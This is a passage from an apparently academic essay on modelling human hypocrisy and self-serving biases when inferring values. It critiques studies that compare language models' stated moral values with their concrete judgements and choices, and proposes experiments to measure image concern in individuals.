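This switching resembles moral licensing but doesn't fit it well. In the moral-balance model, a person with λ = 1 and evenly balanced motives would reverse their previous choice 73 percent of the time. Hausladen and colleagues' switchers changed motive between 39 and 48 percent of the time, and their motive in one round barely helped predict their motive in the next. Hausladen and colleagues interpret this as active experimentation with different strategies, but someone choosing at random would look much the same. The share of switchers was 41 percent in games of seven rounds and zero in games of thirty, which suggests that many people were still working out how to play.

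Stanley and colleagues warn that when a model omits a motive, the remaining terms can absorb its effect and produce estimates that are stable but misleading. For example, a model with no term for the wish to look generous could overestimate altruism.

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) comes closer to separating the two. It models how people explain one another's behaviour, treating norms and desires as separate causes of an act. Everyone in a given setting shares the norms, but desires differ from person to person. When we see someone pick up litter, we usually suppose that they feel obliged to keep the street clean, not that they enjoy the task. The model could correctly attribute a coin flip in Batson's experiment to a norm of fairness, but it would need another term to distinguish people who accept the norm from people who only want others to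 see them following it.

Economists have formulas for that term. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes one by Levitt and List, in which closer scrutiny raises the moral cost of a selfish act, and another by Andreoni and Bernheim, in which people care what an audience will conclude about their fairness. The second explains donations in the dictator game quite well. But no published system appears to include hypocrisy, licensing or self-serving bias in the error model it uses to infer a person's values. The planners described above for the five accounts are proposals that nobody has tested in a working system.

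### Stated values and chosen actions in language models

Language models learn from human ratings of their answers and from a vast amount of text in which people describe what they and others did. They could therefore pick up both the standards people profess and the ways people fall short of them. Two studies have looked for such a gap between professed standards and behavior.

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which newer models have since replaced. Each model rated how much considerations such as fairness and loyalty matter to right and wrong, and then judged 68 short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as an athlete taking a shortcut in a marathon. (Half of the runs used the reverse order.) Among people, the abstract ratings explain 17 to 38 percent of the variation in the concrete judgements. For the two models,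 they explained about 10 percent at most, and the ratings that did predict judgements mostly predicted those about a different value.

Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, but they compared the models' abstract judgements with their concrete ones, and the models never had to act. Their comparison with people is also flawed, because they treated 189 valid runs of GPT-4 as if they were 189 participants. People's abstract ratings help predict their concrete judgements because different people hold different values, whereas repeated runs of one model may differ mostly by chance. A perfectly coherent person who answered both questionnaires 189 times would look like a hypocrite by this measure, because her slips on the first would not predict her slips on the second.

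Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, came closer to comparing values with actions. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 47 Americans who passed attention checks. The models and people first rated how much they resembled 40 short portraits of people with different values. They then chose between actions in dilemmas taken from 3,000 Reddit posts. In one dilemma, a separated father plans to take his three-year-old to a new partner's house without consulting the mother. Each of the four possible actions expressed a different value, such as power, tradition or benevolence.

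| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated values and chosen actions | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between one respondent's choices and another's | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.79 to 0.98 |

Each correlation in the first row is based on only ten values, so the difference between 0.32 and 0.41 could easily be due to chance. Measurement error probably accounts for some of the gap in both columns. When people saw the same dilemma twice, they chose the same action only 69 percent of the time. Rewording the instructions changed the models' questionnaire scores more than their choices (9.3 against 2.5 percent). A person can also value power and still propose a calm meeting with the child's father, because a meeting is more likely to work.

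Huang and colleagues also told four models either to pick the action that best expressed a given value or to answer as a person who strongly held that value. The models picked the intended action 89 percent of the time under the first instruction and somewhat less often under the second. The largest drop was 6.6 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the value of achievement. The researchers call this decline resistance to role-play. It might also reflect accurate role-play, since even very ambitious people don't always choose the ambitious option.

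### Why a gap need not come from human hypocrisy

On average, the models' choices had a correlation of 0.99 with people's choices. This agreement could have arisen even if the models had not learned the gap between stated values and actions from people. Both chose from the same lists of actions, which two language models had written, and some of the actions were probably just better advice than others. Sensible respondents would then make similar choices whatever values they had professed.

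Hypocrisy also benefits the hypocrite. A low correlation shows that two sets of answers differ, but not whether the difference benefits anyone. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* included dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good, and compared the models' answers with those of 285 Americans. But the models were emulating or advising people, and had no money or time of their own to lose.

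Training could also produce a gap between the values a model describes and the decisions it makes, even if no one in the data is a hypocrite. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models, some before and some after the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, the models already had distinct internal patterns for moral concepts such as care and loyalty, and the training changed some of these patterns more than others. The gap would arise if the additional training affected how a model describes its values more than how it resolves a custody dispute.

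Training a model on many authors can have the same effect. Suppose half the writers in a collection praise generosity and give generously, while the other half never mention it and keep their money. None of them is a hypocrite, but a model trained on all of them could learn that people who discuss generosity praise it, and that about half of people keep their money. It would then praise generosity but choose the selfish option about half the time.

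To show that a model had learned hypocrisy from people, researchers would have to train similar models with and without accounts of people failing their own standards, and check whether the gap between the models' stated standards and their behaviour changed. They would also need a measure that shows which way behaviour shifts. *SODE* (2026) provides one for agents built from language models by varying whether an agent is told that others will see its action and measuring how its behaviour changes. More cooperation in public would look like concern for image, although a model could also produce it by imitating what people write about reputation.

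### The data a test would need

To test the proposed error models on people, researchers would need many choices by the same person, with the payoffs held constant while other things change.

| What changes | What a difference in behaviour would measure |
|---|---|
| Whether anyone can see the choice | Concern for social image |
| Whether the person's own money is at stake | Excuses, as opposed to inattention |
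| Whether the person is better or worse off than the other | Self-serving judgement of what is fair |
| Whether a randomly assigned first act was good, neutral or bad | Licensing, cleansing or consistency |
| Whether the person or someone with no stake judges the act | Leniency towards oneself |

The number of choices needed to detect a difference between one person's private and public giving is a serious obstacle. Suppose Marta gives 48 percent of the time in private and 72 percent in public, the difference Bénabou and colleagues found between groups with their price list. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference in her alone, researchers would need about 65 choices in private and 65 in public. If the difference were only 4 percentage points, as it was with direct choices, they would need more than 2,000 of each.

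Researchers can reduce the burden by varying the audience, the role and the stakes in every combination, so that each choice counts towards several comparisons. They can also start from the average effects in a large sample and adjust them using Marta's own choices.

Oliveira and colleagues' cooking game could supply much of this. Participants made about ten onion trips in a one-minute round, so 130 trips would take roughly a quarter of an hour, although trips within a round are not independent. Everyone already played both sides of the kitchen, so researchers could ask after each round how many onions the better-placed chef should share, and see whether the answer depends on which side the person has just played. They could also replace the program with a human partner, so that sharing benefits somebody, and let another participant watch some rounds.

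Other people could then judge recordings of the same rounds without knowing who had played them. These judges have no stake in the outcome but can still be wrong. Stanley and colleagues asked participants to make their own choices and predict one another's. Participants expected people to mind having less than the other player more than having more, but the choices showed the opposite. Researchers should also have the judges play the game, some before judging and some after, so that they know what players give up by sharing.

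Researchers could compare the error models by fitting each one to Marta's public choices and testing how well it predicts her private ones. A model with only noisy rationality predicts no change, while a model with an added term for concern about image predicts that she will share less in private. Even accurate predictions wouldn't show which choices express her values, because deciding that requires a normative assumption. If researchers ask Marta which choices she stands by, they should collect her answer anonymously, since concern about her image could distort it too.
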